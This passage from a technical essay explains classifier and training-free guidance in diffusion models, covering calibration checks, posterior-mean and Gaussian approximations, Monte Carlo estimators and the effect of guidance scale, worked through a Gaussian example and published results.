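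A gradient loss targets the whole conditional score, so the classifier also learns to compensate for errors in the unconditional model. This helps if the aim is to sample from the data's conditional distribution, but the classifier then works properly only with the diffusion model used in its training.

Other researchers trained robust classifiers on inputs slightly altered to cause mistakes. If small changes to the input don't change a classifier's prediction, its output can't fluctuate sharply between nearby inputs.

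A classifier is calibrated if, among all the points to which it gives a probability of 0.3, about 30% meet the condition. *Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation* (2023) compared several ways of guiding and found that lower calibration error went with lower FID. In *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization*, Javid, Bagheri and González-Prelcic (2025) explain that overconfidence is harmful because if the classifier is already almost certain of the class while the image is still half noise, its gradient vanishes and the remaining steps are practically unguided. They fine-tuned a classifier with an added penalty for miscalibration, and FID improved by 0.2, or about 3%. This small gain suggests that calibration is only part of the problem.

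### The signal fades, and the size of the step matters

At high noise, even a perfect classifier's output is close to the prior p(y) for most inputs. Jaiswal and Farooque prove that the average of pₜ(y | x) over the noisy points is p(y) at every noise level, and that its variance never increases with noise and goes to zero as the noisy point loses all information about the original. On MNIST, with the condition "this is a 3", the variance of their learned classifier's output fell by a factor of 492 between steps 100 and 900 of 1,000. High accuracy therefore shouldn't be expected at the noisiest levels, and a strong gradient there is a warning sign.

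The size of the gradient also varies between samples at the same noise level. The gradient of log pₜ(y | x) is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability, so a sample that is unlikely to meet the condition tends to have a larger gradient. Some guidance methods discard this information by rescaling every gradient to a fixed length, usually to make the guidance scale easier to tune.

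To measure what is lost through the rescaling, Jaiswal and Farooque kept the direction of each gradient but, at each noise level, gave every sample the same step size, equal to the average under the ordinary rule. This changed how the guidance was divided among samples but not its total. They also tried a compromise, with each step proportional to 1/q, where q is the classifier's probability. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that met the condition at scale 2 with the first of three classifiers.

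| Condition | Ordinary step | Equal step | Step proportional to 1/q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough red pixels | 99.0 | 80.6 | 89.0 |
| Upper half brighter than lower | 99.7 | 82.5 | 94.3 |

Across the three independently trained classifiers, equal steps did 17.0 to 18.5 percentage points worse than the ordinary rule, while FID differed by at most 1.2. Equal steps also did worse in all 26 further configurations, which used other conditions, scales and samplers, but the gap ranged from 1.1 to 22.4 points. It was small for a filter on molecules and for the class "cat".

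These percentages are the share of samples that meet the condition, measured at a scale where even the ordinary rule isn't designed to sample from p(x | y). The Gaussian example shows the effect on the distribution at scale 1. On clean data the exact guidance term is 2 − x, so a sample at −1 gets a push of 3 and one at 1.9 gets almost none. This difference narrows the distribution. If every sample gets the average push instead, nearly all of them move right by the same amount, and the ODE ends with a nearly correct mean of about 0.96 but a variance of about 0.85 instead of 0.5.

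Rescaling all gradients to the same length at every noise level is even worse, because it makes the step largest at high noise levels, where the gradient is mostly error. With the red-pixel rule at scale 5, all the images met the condition with or without rescaling, but FID was 62.8 without it and 187.0 with it. Many of the images generated with rescaling were a red field with a small object in it.

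### Checks before sampling

A classifier can have a low average loss over all noise levels and still do badly at some of them, so the checks below are worth running separately at perhaps ten levels, on labelled data that the classifier hasn't trained on.

To check the classifier's calibration, one can noise the held-out points, sort the predictions into ten bins of equal width, and compare the average prediction in each bin with the share of its points that meet the condition. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of points in each bin. Jaiswal and Farooque's classifier had an error of about 0.05 for the red-pixel rule and 0.024 for the brightness rule.

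They then repeated the measurement on the sampler's path. They ran the unguided model 2,000 times, recorded the classifier's output along the way, and compared it with whether the finished image met the condition. With 1,000 steps, the error for red pixels was again 0.051. With 100 steps it was 0.155, although the error on noised test images hardly changed. The coarser sampler caused the larger error because it produced images with enough red pixels 46.0% of the time, compared with 31.5% for the finer one. Good calibration on noised data but poor calibration on the sampler's path is therefore a sign of a problem in the diffusion model or the step count, which more classifier training won't fix.

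A classifier that always outputs the base rate p(y) is perfectly calibrated but gives no guidance. It helps to also compare the classifier's accuracy with that of always guessing the more common answer, which was 73.2% for the red-pixel rule. The cross-entropy classifier scored 96.7% on clean images, 77.5% at step 500 and 72.6% at step 750, so by step 750 it could no longer extract useful information from the images. If accuracy falls to the baseline at a noise level where the condition should still be visible, the network is probably too small or undertrained.

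**Gradient norms.** One check is to plot the average length of the guidance term against the noise level. For the red-pixel rule, the average length was largest near step 500 and less than a quarter of that at step 999. A curve that rises towards pure noise means that the classifier has learned something spurious there. Another check is to move each noisy point by a small random amount, much smaller than the noise already in it, and measure how much the gradient changes. This can detect rapid, small-scale variation in the classifier's output that calibration can't.

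If no two clean data points are more than D apart, the exact guidance term has norm at most aD/(1 − a²), so a classifier gradient larger than this must be wrong. The limit is too loose to catch many errors on images, but it can immediately reveal them on a table with a few columns.

The most direct check compares the classifier's gradient with an estimate from rollouts, which don't use the classifier. As shown earlier, the guidance term is a/(1 − a²) times the difference between the average of the clean points that could have produced x and meet the condition, and the average of all clean points that could have produced x. To estimate both averages, we run the unguided random sampler from x to the end many times and apply the labelling rule to the finished samples.

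In the Gaussian example with a = 0.5 and x = 0, the finished samples average 0. Weighting each sample by exp(−(x₀ − 2)²/2) raises the average to 0.857. Multiplying the difference between the two averages by 0.5/0.75 gives 0.571, which matches the exact guidance term.

Jaiswal and Farooque did this for the digit 3, with 50 noisy images per noise level and 1,000 rollouts from each image. They compared the directions of the two gradients by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones. From step 400 upwards, the average cosine was between 0.47 and 0.54. At lower noise, nearly all the rollouts from a given image ended the same way, so too few ended the other way to form an average.

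A cosine of 0.5 is far above chance but still far from exact. Two vectors of equal length at that angle differ by a vector as long as either of them. Part of the gap comes from the reference, which is noisy and contains the diffusion model's errors, so the cosine understates the classifier's quality by an unknown amount. Comparing estimates from two halves of the rollouts shows how much of the gap is noise. If the two estimates agree with each other no better than the classifier agrees with them, more rollouts are needed to judge the classifier.

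The compute needed for the check depends on the model. For the digits, computing the reference took 5 million network evaluations at step 100 and 45 million at step 900, which is more than most people will run for a routine check of an image model. A diffusion model for tables is usually small enough to check at every noise level.

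## Using a classifier or rule defined only on clean data

Training a noise-dependent classifier takes minutes if labelled data are at hand, but many people who build guided samplers never train one. Some downloaded the diffusion model without its data. Others condition on something that changes every time. For example, a hospital that reconstructs scans from a few measurements has new measurements for each patient, and a new scanner setting changes how images and measurements relate. In these cases, a classifier for clean data usually exists already, often as an exact formula. According to *One step further with Monte-Carlo sampler to guide diffusion better* (2026), using it directly is appealing because the sampler needs only the gradient of a clean loss at every step, with no retraining and no classifier for noisy data.

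The exact guidance term depends on the average of the clean classifier over all the clean points that could have produced the noisy point x. Generating enough of these clean points at every step is slow, so people replace the average with something faster to compute.

### The clean gradient at the noisy point

The crudest substitute treats the noisy point as clean and uses the gradient of log p(y | x) there. This is exact when the noise is zero. At high noise the point is mostly noise, and the clean gradient is far too strong. In the Gaussian example the clean gradient is 2 − x at every noise level. At a = 0.1 and x = 0 it equals 2, whereas the exact term a(2 − ax)/(2 − a²) is about 0.1.

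Under the probability flow ODE with this guidance term, each sample's distance from 2, the thermometer reading, shrinks in proportion to 1/a. A sampler that starts at a = 0.01 therefore reduces this distance to a hundredth of its initial value. The samples end up distributed as N(1.98, 0.0001) instead of N(1, 0.5), so nearly all of them are very close to the reading.

Scassola, Saccani and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Conditioning of Score-Based Diffusion Models by Neuro-Symbolic Constraints*, fade the clean gradient in. They write the condition as a function c(x), so that the target density is proportional to p(x) exp(c(x)), and use

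guided score = ∇ log pₜ(x) + g(t) ∇c(x)

Here t runs from 0 (clean data) to 1 (pure noise), and the time weight g(t) falls from 1 to 0, so the guided score is right at both ends. They mostly tried two weights. One is linear, g(t) = 1 − t. The other is based on the signal-to-noise ratio and is 1/√(1 + σ²) for data of variance 1 with added noise of variance σ². This weight equals a in the noising formula used here, and they recommend trying it first. No derivation supports either weight at intermediate t, and in the Gaussian example both are too large at high noise.

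Scassola and colleagues correct some of the resulting error by continuing to sample with Langevin dynamics once the noise level reaches zero, where the guided score is exact. Each step moves the point by ε times the score and adds normal noise of variance 2ε. In the Gaussian example, the ODE with the signal-to-noise weight gives N(1.26, 0.14), and 200 Langevin steps with ε = 0.01 then bring the samples to N(1.00, 0.50).

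This repair works well when the distribution has a single peak. If the data form separate groups, Langevin steps rarely move a sample from one group to another, so they do little to correct wrong proportions between groups. The steps also need an accurate score at almost no noise, which is hard to learn because the training target −ε/b grows without limit as b goes to zero. Scassola and colleagues limited the factor by which their network scales its output and trained with large batches. They ran 2,000 to 4,000 Langevin steps on a table of wine measurements, 10 on a census table and 0 to 20 on images.

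### Turning a rule into a gradient

A hard rule such as "total spending is at least 500 euros" has no useful gradient. Its value is 0 or 1, and it changes only at the threshold. Scassola and colleagues replace each inequality u ≥ v with

c = −ln(1 + exp(−k(u − v)))

so that exp(c) climbs smoothly from 0 to 1 around the threshold, and a larger k makes the climb steeper. Suppose spending has a standard deviation of 200 euros and k is 30 per standard deviation. A customer who spends 480 euros then gets the value 0.05, one who spends 500 gets 0.5 and one who spends 520 gets 0.95. The gradient never exceeds k, however far a record is from meeting the rule.

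Logical formulas follow from a few operations on these functions:

| Formula | Soft version |
|---|---|
| A and B | c(A) + c(B) |
| A or B | ln(exp c(A) + exp c(B) − exp(c(A) + c(B))) |
| not A | ln(1 − exp c(A)) |
| u = v | u ≥ v and u ≤ v |

"If A then B" becomes "not A, or B". Because the formula for "not" can cause numerical problems, each expression is rewritten until negation applies only to single inequalities, which are then flipped. The same method can enforce rules that relate several records. To generate pairs of wines in which one has more alcohol than the other, the program adds the gradient of the joint rule to each wine's score.

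The soft rule differs slightly from the hard one, so even exact sampling from it would produce some customers just below 500 euros. Raising k reduces their number but makes the last sampling steps more delicate. For most tables, k = 30 was enough. For images, Scassola and colleagues adjusted the strength by hand, so the target was not fixed in advance. On the wine table and on epidemic curves, their samples matched the correct distribution much more closely than those of universal guidance, a popular image method.

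### The classifier at the average

Universal guidance belongs to a family that makes better use of the diffusion model. The score gives the average of all the clean points that could have produced x, through Tweedie's formula:

E[x₀ | x] = (x + b² ∇ log pₜ(x)) / a

The posterior-mean approximation evaluates the clean classifier at the average clean sample given the noisy point, then differentiates the result with respect to that point by backpropagating through the diffusion network. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling for General Noisy Inverse Problems* (2022) introduced this approximation for noisy measurements, including nonlinear ones, and many later methods build on it.

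The exact calculation applies the classifier to each possible clean point and then averages the results. The posterior-mean approximation averages the clean points first and then applies the classifier once. For example, a noisy customer record might come from someone who spends 300 euros with probability 0.7 or 900 euros with probability 0.3, and the classifier might return 1 for spending of at least 500 euros and 0 otherwise. The exact probability of spending at least 500 euros is 0.3, but the average is 480 euros, so the approximation gives 0. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the exact answer is 0.4, but the average is 540 euros, so the approximation gives 1. In both cases, the approximation applies the classifier to an amount that no customer in the example spends.

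Gleich and Schmidler (2026), in *Multilevel and Sequential Monte Carlo for Training-Free Diffusion Guidance*, point to the same two weaknesses. If the plausible clean points form several groups, their average often lies in the empty space between the groups. If a hard condition is rare, the average at high noise almost never meets it, so the method estimates a probability of zero even though some plausible points meet it.

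There is also a smaller error because the network only estimates the average, which *One step further with Monte-Carlo sampler to guide diffusion better* counts as a second approximation. This error shrinks as the diffusion model improves, but the error from swapping the two operations does not.

*Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models* (2023) uses the posterior-mean approximation in its forward step and adds a backward step for images that still don't match the condition. The backward step searches for the change to the predicted clean image that best satisfies the condition, then translates that change back to the noisy image. Because this is optimization toward a single best point, it doesn't keep all the acceptable points in their right proportions, as sampling must. In the Gaussian example, a completed search always moves the predicted temperature to 2, so every sample would end there.

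Users of diffusion posterior sampling often also change the size of the guidance term. *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?* (Burns and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) describes the usual implementation, which divides the term by the distance between the measurement and the value predicted from the average clean point, then multiplies it by a tuned constant ζ. In one dimension, the division leaves only the direction of the push, much like the equal steps tried with noise-dependent classifiers. With ζ = 0.5, the Gaussian example again ends with a nearly correct mean but far too large a variance. Samples can therefore look right after ζ is tuned even when their spread is seriously wrong.

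### Allowing for the spread

The Gaussian approximation keeps more information than the posterior-mean approximation. It replaces the distribution of plausible clean points with a normal distribution that has the correct mean and a chosen variance. If the measurement is linear and its error is normal, the integral has a closed form, in which the spread of the clean points adds to the variance of the measurement error. Burns and Fridovich-Keil point out that the posterior-mean approximation leaves out this added variance.

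In the Gaussian example, the denominator of the exact guidance term is 2 − a², of which 1 − a² is the omitted variance. Without that variance, the posterior-mean approximation gives a(2 − ax), which points in the right direction but is too large by a factor of 2 − a². That factor is 2 in pure noise and 1 on clean data.

To see where this leads, put a(2 − ax) into the ODE with a as the clock:

dx/da = 2 − ax

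A sample that starts at z ends at

e^(−1/2) (z + 2 ∫₀¹ e^(s²/2) ds) ≈ 1.45 + 0.61 z

so the samples follow N(1.45, 0.37). They are too close to the reading and too similar to one another. For the room this means that 18% of the samples are more than two degrees above the usual temperature, when the correct share is 8%.

The table lists the final distribution for each substitute at a guidance scale of 1, assuming vanishingly small steps, a start in pure noise and, for the linear weight, the common noise schedule. No row includes Langevin steps. The reverse-time SDE gives different numbers with the same guidance terms.

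| Guidance term | ODE | SDE |
|---|---|---|
| Clean gradient, full strength | N(2.00, 0.00) | N(1.33, 0.33) |
| Clean gradient, linear weight | N(1.63, 0.03) | N(1.19, 0.38) |
| Clean gradient, signal-to-noise weight | N(1.26, 0.14) | N(1.14, 0.38) |
| Posterior-mean approximation | N(1.45, 0.37) | N(1.26, 0.43) |
| Gaussian approximation | N(1.00, 0.50) | N(1.00, 0.50) |
| True conditional distribution | N(1.00, 0.50) | N(1.00, 0.50) |

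The SDE does better because the fresh noise it adds erases much of the early error, as it did with an inexact start, and because every substitute becomes more accurate as the noise level falls to zero. The distributions in the first four rows are still too close to the reading and too narrow under both equations.

The Gaussian approximation is exact here only because the data are normal. *Calibrated Test-Time Guidance for Bayesian Inference* (Geyfman, Draxler and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple case where it fails. The data come equally from two normal distributions of variance 1, centred at μ and −μ, and the measurement is 0. For a noisy point at 0, the plausible clean points lie in two groups on either side, but the approximating normal distribution puts most of its weight between them. With μ = 3, a measurement error of variance 0.1, and the noise level at which a² = 0.5, the approximation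 overstates the probability of the measurement by a factor of 6.5, and its guidance term near zero is almost five times too strong.

Burns and Fridovich-Keil saw the same error in small test problems where they could compute the unconditional score exactly, so a badly trained diffusion model did not cause it. With data that had several modes, Gaussian approximations sometimes generated samples from modes that were inconsistent with the measurement, even when the measurement was linear and the true conditional distribution had a single mode.

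Much of the benefit of the Gaussian approximation may come from a better step size. Moroy, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Your Guidance Weights Right in diffusion and flow-matching posterior sampling*, fit the step size directly. They take clean data points, simulate a measurement for each and add noise to the points. At each noise level, they then use least squares to find the two weights, one for the unconditional score and one for the guidance term, that best predict the noise. In the Gaussian example, this would return the exact weights, 1 and 1/(2 − a²). Their preferred version fits the weights along simulated sampling paths instead, because a sampler with an imperfect guidance term visits different noisy points from those produced by adding noise to data.

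With fitted weights, diffusion samplers needed 50 steps instead of 1,000 without a significant loss of reconstruction quality. But good reconstructions don't show that a sampler draws from the right distribution. Two numbers per noise level also can't correct a guidance term whose error varies from one noisy point to another, as it does between the two groups above.

### Why more computation does not help

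Geyfman and colleagues prove that the posterior-mean approximation is not consistent, meaning that it does not approach the right value as the amount of computation grows. If the clean classifier reaches its highest value M at the average of the plausible clean points for some noisy point, the approximation returns M there. The exact answer averages the classifier over all the plausible clean points, some of which score below M, so it is smaller than M. In the Gaussian example with a = 0.5, the noisy point x = 4 has an average clean temperature of 2. The approximation gives the highest possible weight, 1, while the exact average is 1/√1.75, or about 0.76.

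The theorem establishes only that the value is wrong somewhere, and a value wrong by a constant factor would do no harm. Nearly correct values can also have a poor gradient, as they did with the rippled classifiers, and *Provable Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inversion* (2025) raises this objection to methods that approximate the probability first. Burns and Fridovich-Keil similarly object that the original error bound for diffusion posterior sampling covers the probability density but not the score. The table above is better evidence of harm in the samples, because the error remains even though the steps are already vanishingly small.

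Many implementations of the Gaussian approximation draw K clean points from the normal distribution and average the classifier over them. Increasing K makes the average more precise, but it converges to the average over the wrong distribution. Geyfman and colleagues checked this on a problem with a known answer. They estimated the average clean point given both the noisy point and the condition, 100 times for each K. As K grew, the scatter between runs fell towards zero for every method, but the systematic error fell to zero only for their two estimators.

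### Averaging over real candidates

Both estimators draw K clean candidates from the diffusion model itself, starting from the current noisy point. The gradient-free estimator weights each candidate x⁽ⁱ⁾ by the clean classifier's value, wᵢ = p(y | x⁽ⁱ⁾), and computes

guided score ≈ Σ wᵢ (a x⁽ⁱ⁾ − x)/b² / Σ wᵢ

Reweighting K candidates at every step replaces the sum of the unconditional score and the guidance term. The same reweighting, applied to finished samples, can check a noise-dependent classifier. It doesn't need the classifier's gradient, so the classifier can be a hard rule or an external program. With too few candidates, the samples stay close to unconditional ones, and with K = 1 the weight cancels and the condition has no effect.

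In the gradient-based estimator, each candidate is a differentiable function of the noisy point and some random numbers. The estimator sums the gradients of the classifier values and divides by the sum of the values. Differentiating through the whole sampling process takes a lot of memory. The gradient-free estimator was generally steadier here, although statisticians usually expect gradients to reduce the noise in such estimates. Its result is a weighted average of actual candidates and so stays among them, whereas a single steep gradient can throw the gradient-based estimate far off.

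Geyfman and colleagues tested both on five standard problems in Bayesian inference with 2 to 10 unknowns. They measured C2ST, the accuracy of a classifier trained to separate guided samples from 10,000 correct ones. A value of 0.5 means the classifier cannot tell them apart, and 1 means it always can. The table shows three of the problems and the average over all five, with the best settings for each method.

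| Method | Normal data | Unknown means and variances | Two moons | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-free estimator | 0.505 | 0.584 | 0.525 | 0.527 |
| Gradient-based estimator | 0.507 | 0.789 | 0.852 | 0.681 |
| Posterior-mean approximation | 0.633 | 0.998 | 0.929 | 0.803 |
| Gaussian approximation | 0.621 | 0.894 | 0.854 | 0.750 |
| Markov chain sampler, no diffusion | 0.514 | 0.627 | 0.603 | 0.553 |

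The existing approximations did badly even though Geyfman and colleagues tuned the guidance scales for those methods over six orders of magnitude and ran their own estimators only at scale 1. The Gaussian approximation can be exact on normal data, but it did badly there because the method used the spread that would be correct for data with variance 1, and the data had variance 0.1. At high noise, that spread was ten times too wide. Anyone who uses the Gaussian approximation should set its variance from the data.

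These problems favor the new estimators because the data distributions are normal or uniform, so exact formulas produced candidates in milliseconds. An ordinary Markov chain sampler did nearly as well. With a real diffusion model, every candidate takes many network evaluations. An outer sampler with N steps and K candidates per step needs KN(N − 1)/2 evaluations, or about 256 million for N = 1,000 and K = 512. Limiting each candidate to 50 steps reduces this to 25.6 million. Geyfman and colleagues also propose a shortcut for one-step generators, which predicts a clean point, adds fresh noise back to the current level, and predicts again. They present this as a heuristic, without a proof that the candidates follow the right distribution.

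A test on 100 simulated telescope measurements of black holes compared the posterior-mean approximation with the gradient-free estimator, using PSNR, which measures in decibels how close a reconstruction is to the true image. The posterior-mean approximation reached 25.86 dB in 24 seconds per image. The gradient-free estimator with 512 candidates reached 26.10 dB, which took about 23 hours with 50-step candidates and 2.9 minutes with the shortcut. With 128 candidates it reached 25.36 dB, below the posterior-mean approximation, and with 65,536 it reached 27.08 dB after about six hours.

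I would not read the black-hole results as evidence about the conditional distribution. PSNR measures closeness to one true image, so a sampler that always returned the same good guess would score well. The 23-hour version also used a guidance scale of 0.003, so its target was not p(x | y). The evidence for correct proportions comes from the five small problems.

Sharp or rare conditions remain hard for any method of this kind. If only 1% of the candidates meet a hard rule, Gleich and Schmidler's simple bound calls for about 100,000 candidates at a single noisy point to keep the relative error below 10% with 90% probability. They use coarser sampling runs to reduce the computation, and use the estimates to weight and resample a population of samples instead of computing a gradient. Geyfman and colleagues acknowledge that their estimators break down when the condition confines the data to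 a set so thin that no candidate lands in it. *Posterior Sampling by Combining Diffusion Models with Annealed Langevin Dynamics* (2025) cites a proof that no general algorithm can guarantee both speed and robustness, since conditional sampling can be exponentially harder than unconditional sampling.

### When a substitute is good enough

*Conditional sampling within generative diffusion models* (2024) describes the posterior-mean approximation as a first-order linearisation, which replaces the clean classifier with its tangent at the average clean point. If the classifier is linear over the plausible clean points, deviations on either side of the average cancel, and its value at the average point equals its average value over those points. Otherwise, the leading error is half the classifier's curvature times the variance of the plausible points. This error is small if the classifier is nearly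 linear over those points, or if the noise is so low that they lie close together.

If the thermometer's error has variance s² instead of 1, the posterior-mean term is too large by a factor of 1 + (1 − a²)/s², and the ODE ends with variance e^(−1/s²) instead of the correct s²/(1 + s²). For an imprecise thermometer with s² = 10, these variances are 0.905 and 0.909, a negligible difference. For a precise one with s² = 0.1, they are 0.00005 and 0.091, so the samples are practically identical when they should still vary. The approximation is therefore riskiest for precise measurements and sharp thresholds.

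*DAISI* (2025) notes that the approximation is known to work well in many inverse problems, which involve reconstructing an object from indirect measurements. This is consistent with the calculation when the goal is one good reconstruction, because the samples in the example fall in a plausible region even when their spread is wrong. It is weak evidence that the same method can estimate how uncertain the reconstruction is.

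A user can test the swap before relying on it. At a few noise levels, draw several hundred candidates from the unguided random sampler for each of some noisy points, and compare the average of the clean classifier with its value at the average candidate. For a small table there is an even cheaper reference. Burns and Fridovich-Keil treat the training data themselves as the whole distribution, so the noise-dependent probability is just a weighted average over the rows:

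pₜ(y | x) ≈ Σ wᵢ(x) p(y | xᵢ)

where wᵢ(x) is the probability that row i produced the noisy point. Its gradient can stand beside that of any substitute. The comparison needs more rows as the noise falls, because in the end only the nearest row has any weight, but the substitutes do most of their damage at high noise, where a modest table is enough.

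## Choosing the guidance scale

With a good guidance term, the sampler follows p(x | y) when the guidance scale γ is 1. Raising γ above 1 does not in general sample the tilted distribution, even if the score, the classifier and the steps are all exact, although people often believe it does.

Most theorists have studied this question for classifier-free guidance. Their results carry over, because with exact models both methods follow the same guided score.

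### The power belongs inside the average

An exact noise-dependent classifier averages the clean classifier's values. For the tilted distribution it must average their γ-th powers instead, which gives the guidance term

∇ log ∫ p(y | x₀)^γ p(x₀ | xₜ = x) dx₀

Multiplying the ordinary guidance term by γ takes the average first and the power afterwards:

∇ log [∫ p(y | x₀) p(x₀ | xₜ = x) dx₀]^γ

Geyfman and colleagues prove that, for any positive scale other than 1, the second version is wrong at some noisy point unless the clean classifier is constant.

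A hard rule such as "total spending is at least 500 euros" shows the difference. Its classifier on clean data returns 0 or 1, and raising either value to a positive power γ doesn't change it. The tilted distribution is therefore the conditional distribution at every scale, so the correct guidance term stays the same, but setting γ = 3 triples it.

Guidance is sometimes described as sampling from a separately tilted distribution at every noise level, as the scaled term seems to suggest. Gao, Zha and colleagues (2025) show in *REG* that these targets are inconsistent, because the distribution at one noise level determines the distribution at the next. Their corrected version raises the classifier probability to the guidance scale before averaging over clean images, not after. It also changes the starting distribution, which real samplers leave at standard normal noise.

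### Scale 3 in the Gaussian example

In the Gaussian example, the power γ turns the weight into exp(−γ(x − 2)²/2), as if the thermometer's error had variance 1/γ. The exact guidance term for the tilted distribution and the scaled term that samplers use are then

exact: γa(2 − ax) / (1 + γ(1 − a²))

scaled: γa(2 − ax) / (2 − a²)

The scaled classifier gradient matches the exact guidance term on clean data, but near pure noise it is too large by a factor of (1 + γ)/2, which is 2 at γ = 3.

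For the probability flow ODE, the unconditional part cancels as before, leaving

dx/da = γ(2 − ax) / (2 − a²)

At γ = 3 a sample that starts at z follows

x(a) = 3a − a³ + z ((2 − a²)/2)^(3/2)

and ends at 2 + z/√8. Standard normal starting points therefore end as N(2, 0.125), whereas the tilted distribution is N(1.5, 0.25) and the true conditional distribution N(1, 0.5). The first term explains the overshoot. Early in sampling the points head for 3, three times the conditional mean, and the later pull towards the reading of 2 brings them only part of the way back. Xia, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Rectified Diffusion Guidance for Conditional Generation*, solved the same problem with all variances doubled and also found that scale 3 doubles the mean.

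For the reverse-time SDE, it helps to follow the product r = ax and use τ = a² as the clock, running from 0 to 1. The equation becomes

dr = γ(2 − r)/(2 − τ) dτ + dw

with r = 0 at the start and r = x at the end. The distance between the mean of r and the reading shrinks by a factor of 2^γ in total, so the final mean is 2(1 − 2^(−γ)). Noise that enters at time τ has shrunk by a factor of (2 − τ)^γ by the end, so the final variance is

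∫₀¹ (2 − τ)^(−2γ) dτ = (1 − 2^(1−2γ)) / (2γ − 1)

At scale 3 this gives N(1.75, 0.194). Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, derived both variances for a version of this example with doubled variances and used them to show that guidance does not sample the tilted distribution.

| Scale | Tilted distribution | Reverse-time SDE | Probability flow ODE |
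|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | N(1.00, 0.500) | N(1.00, 0.500) | N(1.00, 0.500) |
| 1.5 | N(1.20, 0.400) | N(1.29, 0.375) | N(1.35, 0.354) |
| 2 | N(1.33, 0.333) | N(1.50, 0.292) | N(1.62, 0.250) |
| 3 | N(1.50, 0.250) | N(1.75, 0.194) | N(2.00, 0.125) |
| 5 | N(1.67, 0.167) | N(1.94, 0.111) | N(2.33, 0.031) |

At scale 5, the ODE's average room temperature is higher than both the usual temperature and the thermometer reading. The mean of a tilted distribution lies between those two at every scale, so the ODE's output at scale 5 doesn't match any tilted distribution.

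The same calculation covers a more or less precise thermometer. Let k be the share of the variance that the reading removes, here 0.5, and R the reading, here 2. Then:

- The ODE ends with variance (1 − k)^γ.
- The SDE ends with mean R[1 − (1 − k)^γ] and variance [(1 − k) − (1 − k)^(2γ)] / (k(2γ − 1)).
- The tilted distribution has variance (1 − k)/(1 + (γ − 1)k).

At a guidance scale of 3, a vague condition with k = 0.1 gives an ODE variance of 0.73, and the difference from the tilted distribution's 0.75 hardly matters. With a precise condition, k = 0.9, the ODE variance is 0.001 and the tilted distribution's is 0.036.

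The difference matters most to people who, like the grid operator, plan to undo the tilt by reweighting their samples. Reweighting draws from the tilted distribution N(1.5, 0.25) gives exactly N(1, 0.5), but reweighting draws from the ODE's N(2, 0.125) gives N(2, 0.167), which leaves the mean unchanged.

*Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that above scale 1, the guided score "no longer corresponds to any valid probabilistic model". At any single noise level it is still the score of some density, but no clean distribution, once noised, has these scores at every level. In the Gaussian example at scale 3, the guided score near pure noise matches data with mean 3 and variance −0.5, which is impossible.

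### What the sampler draws from instead

Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, give an exact formula for the ODE. Write g for the guidance term. The density of finished samples at x is proportional to

p(x) p(y | x)^γ × exp(−½ γ(γ − 1) ∫ β |g|² dt)

where the integral runs along the path that ends at x. The first part is the tilted density. The second part penalises points whose paths needed a lot of guidance. It is constant at γ = 1, and in the Gaussian example at γ = 3 it turns N(1.5, 0.25) into N(2, 0.125), as it should.

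Computing the integral for a real model requires running every path backwards, so the formula is more useful for explaining errors than for correcting them. Jiang and Ma tested it on ten equally spaced points on a circle, with a condition that makes four of them twice as likely as the other six. The tilted distribution gives those four points equal shares at any scale. In 200,000 samples drawn with 50 DDIM steps, the rarest of the four appeared 0.67 times as often as the most common at scale 3, and 0.10 times as often at scale 9, where the two outer points of the four had almost disappeared. The formula's predicted shares for all ten points were within a total variation distance of about 0.02 of the sampled shares.

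For someone generating patient records, this is a worse failure than overemphasizing the condition, because the model could generate very different numbers of patients from two groups that are equally likely to return, for reasons unrelated to returning.

A constant scale is too strong at high noise, which is part of the problem. In the Gaussian example, the scale that would produce the tilted distribution for γ = 3 rises from 1.5 in pure noise to 3 on clean data. On the circle, Jiang and Ma compared the constant scale with one that has the same average but shifts guidance away from the highest noise levels. With the shifted scale at an average of 9, the rarest favoured point appeared 0.81 times as often as the most common one. *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from a one-dimensional example with exact denoisers.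 Guidance at high noise wiped out one of two peaks, and switching it off at high noise restored the peak. Neither remedy gives the exact tilted distribution in general.

Bradley and Nakkiran explain the stochastic sampler by splitting each tiny step of the guided SDE into a step of the probability flow ODE for the true conditional distribution and a step of Langevin dynamics towards a tilted distribution at the current noise level. The SDE uses the guided score at full weight, and the ODE uses the conditional score at half weight. Subtracting the second from the first leaves half of a guided score with scale 2γ − 1, which drives the Langevin step. At γ = 3, the Langevin step therefore moves samples towards a noisy distribution tilted with scale 5. One step per noise level is too few to reach that distribution, so the samples end somewhere between the conditional distribution and a much sharper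 one. The ODE sampler has no Langevin step, which is why the two samplers agree at scale 1 and differ at any other.

Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, solved a case where the conditional distribution has several peaks. Guidance stretches the peaks away from the centre in proportion to γ, then shifts weight towards the sample generated from zero starting noise. The shift is bounded, so other peaks survive at large scales. They checked this on an image model, using prompts whose results split almost evenly between two versions, such as a subject facing left or right. As the scale rose, the version closer to the zero-noise image took a growing share, but some variety remained even at high scales.

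Their model assumes that the unconditional distribution is a single normal distribution and that the conditional one is a mixture that can spread wider. The wider spread is impossible under Bayes' rule, since p(x | y) can never exceed p(x)/p(y). The calculation therefore describes classifier-free guidance with a crude unconditional network, which they argue is the realistic case. We can conclude little from it about a good unconditional model with a good classifier.

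### Towards the edge of the class

Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) proved in *What does guidance do?* that a large scale can push the ODE's samples to the edge of a class. Suppose two equally common classes lie on separate intervals, one to the left of zero and one to the right, and guidance targets the right-hand class. Every point in the right-hand interval certainly belongs to that class, so the tilted distribution is the same at every scale above zero. The guided samples still crowd towards the end of the interval farthest from the other class, and the probability of landing elsewhere falls exponentially with the scale.

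They prove a similar result for two normal classes, N(1, 1) and N(−1, 1). With guidance scale γ = 1 + w, nearly all samples for the N(1, 1) class end beyond √w when w is large. At γ = 101, √w is 10, while the tilted distribution peaks at about 2.5.

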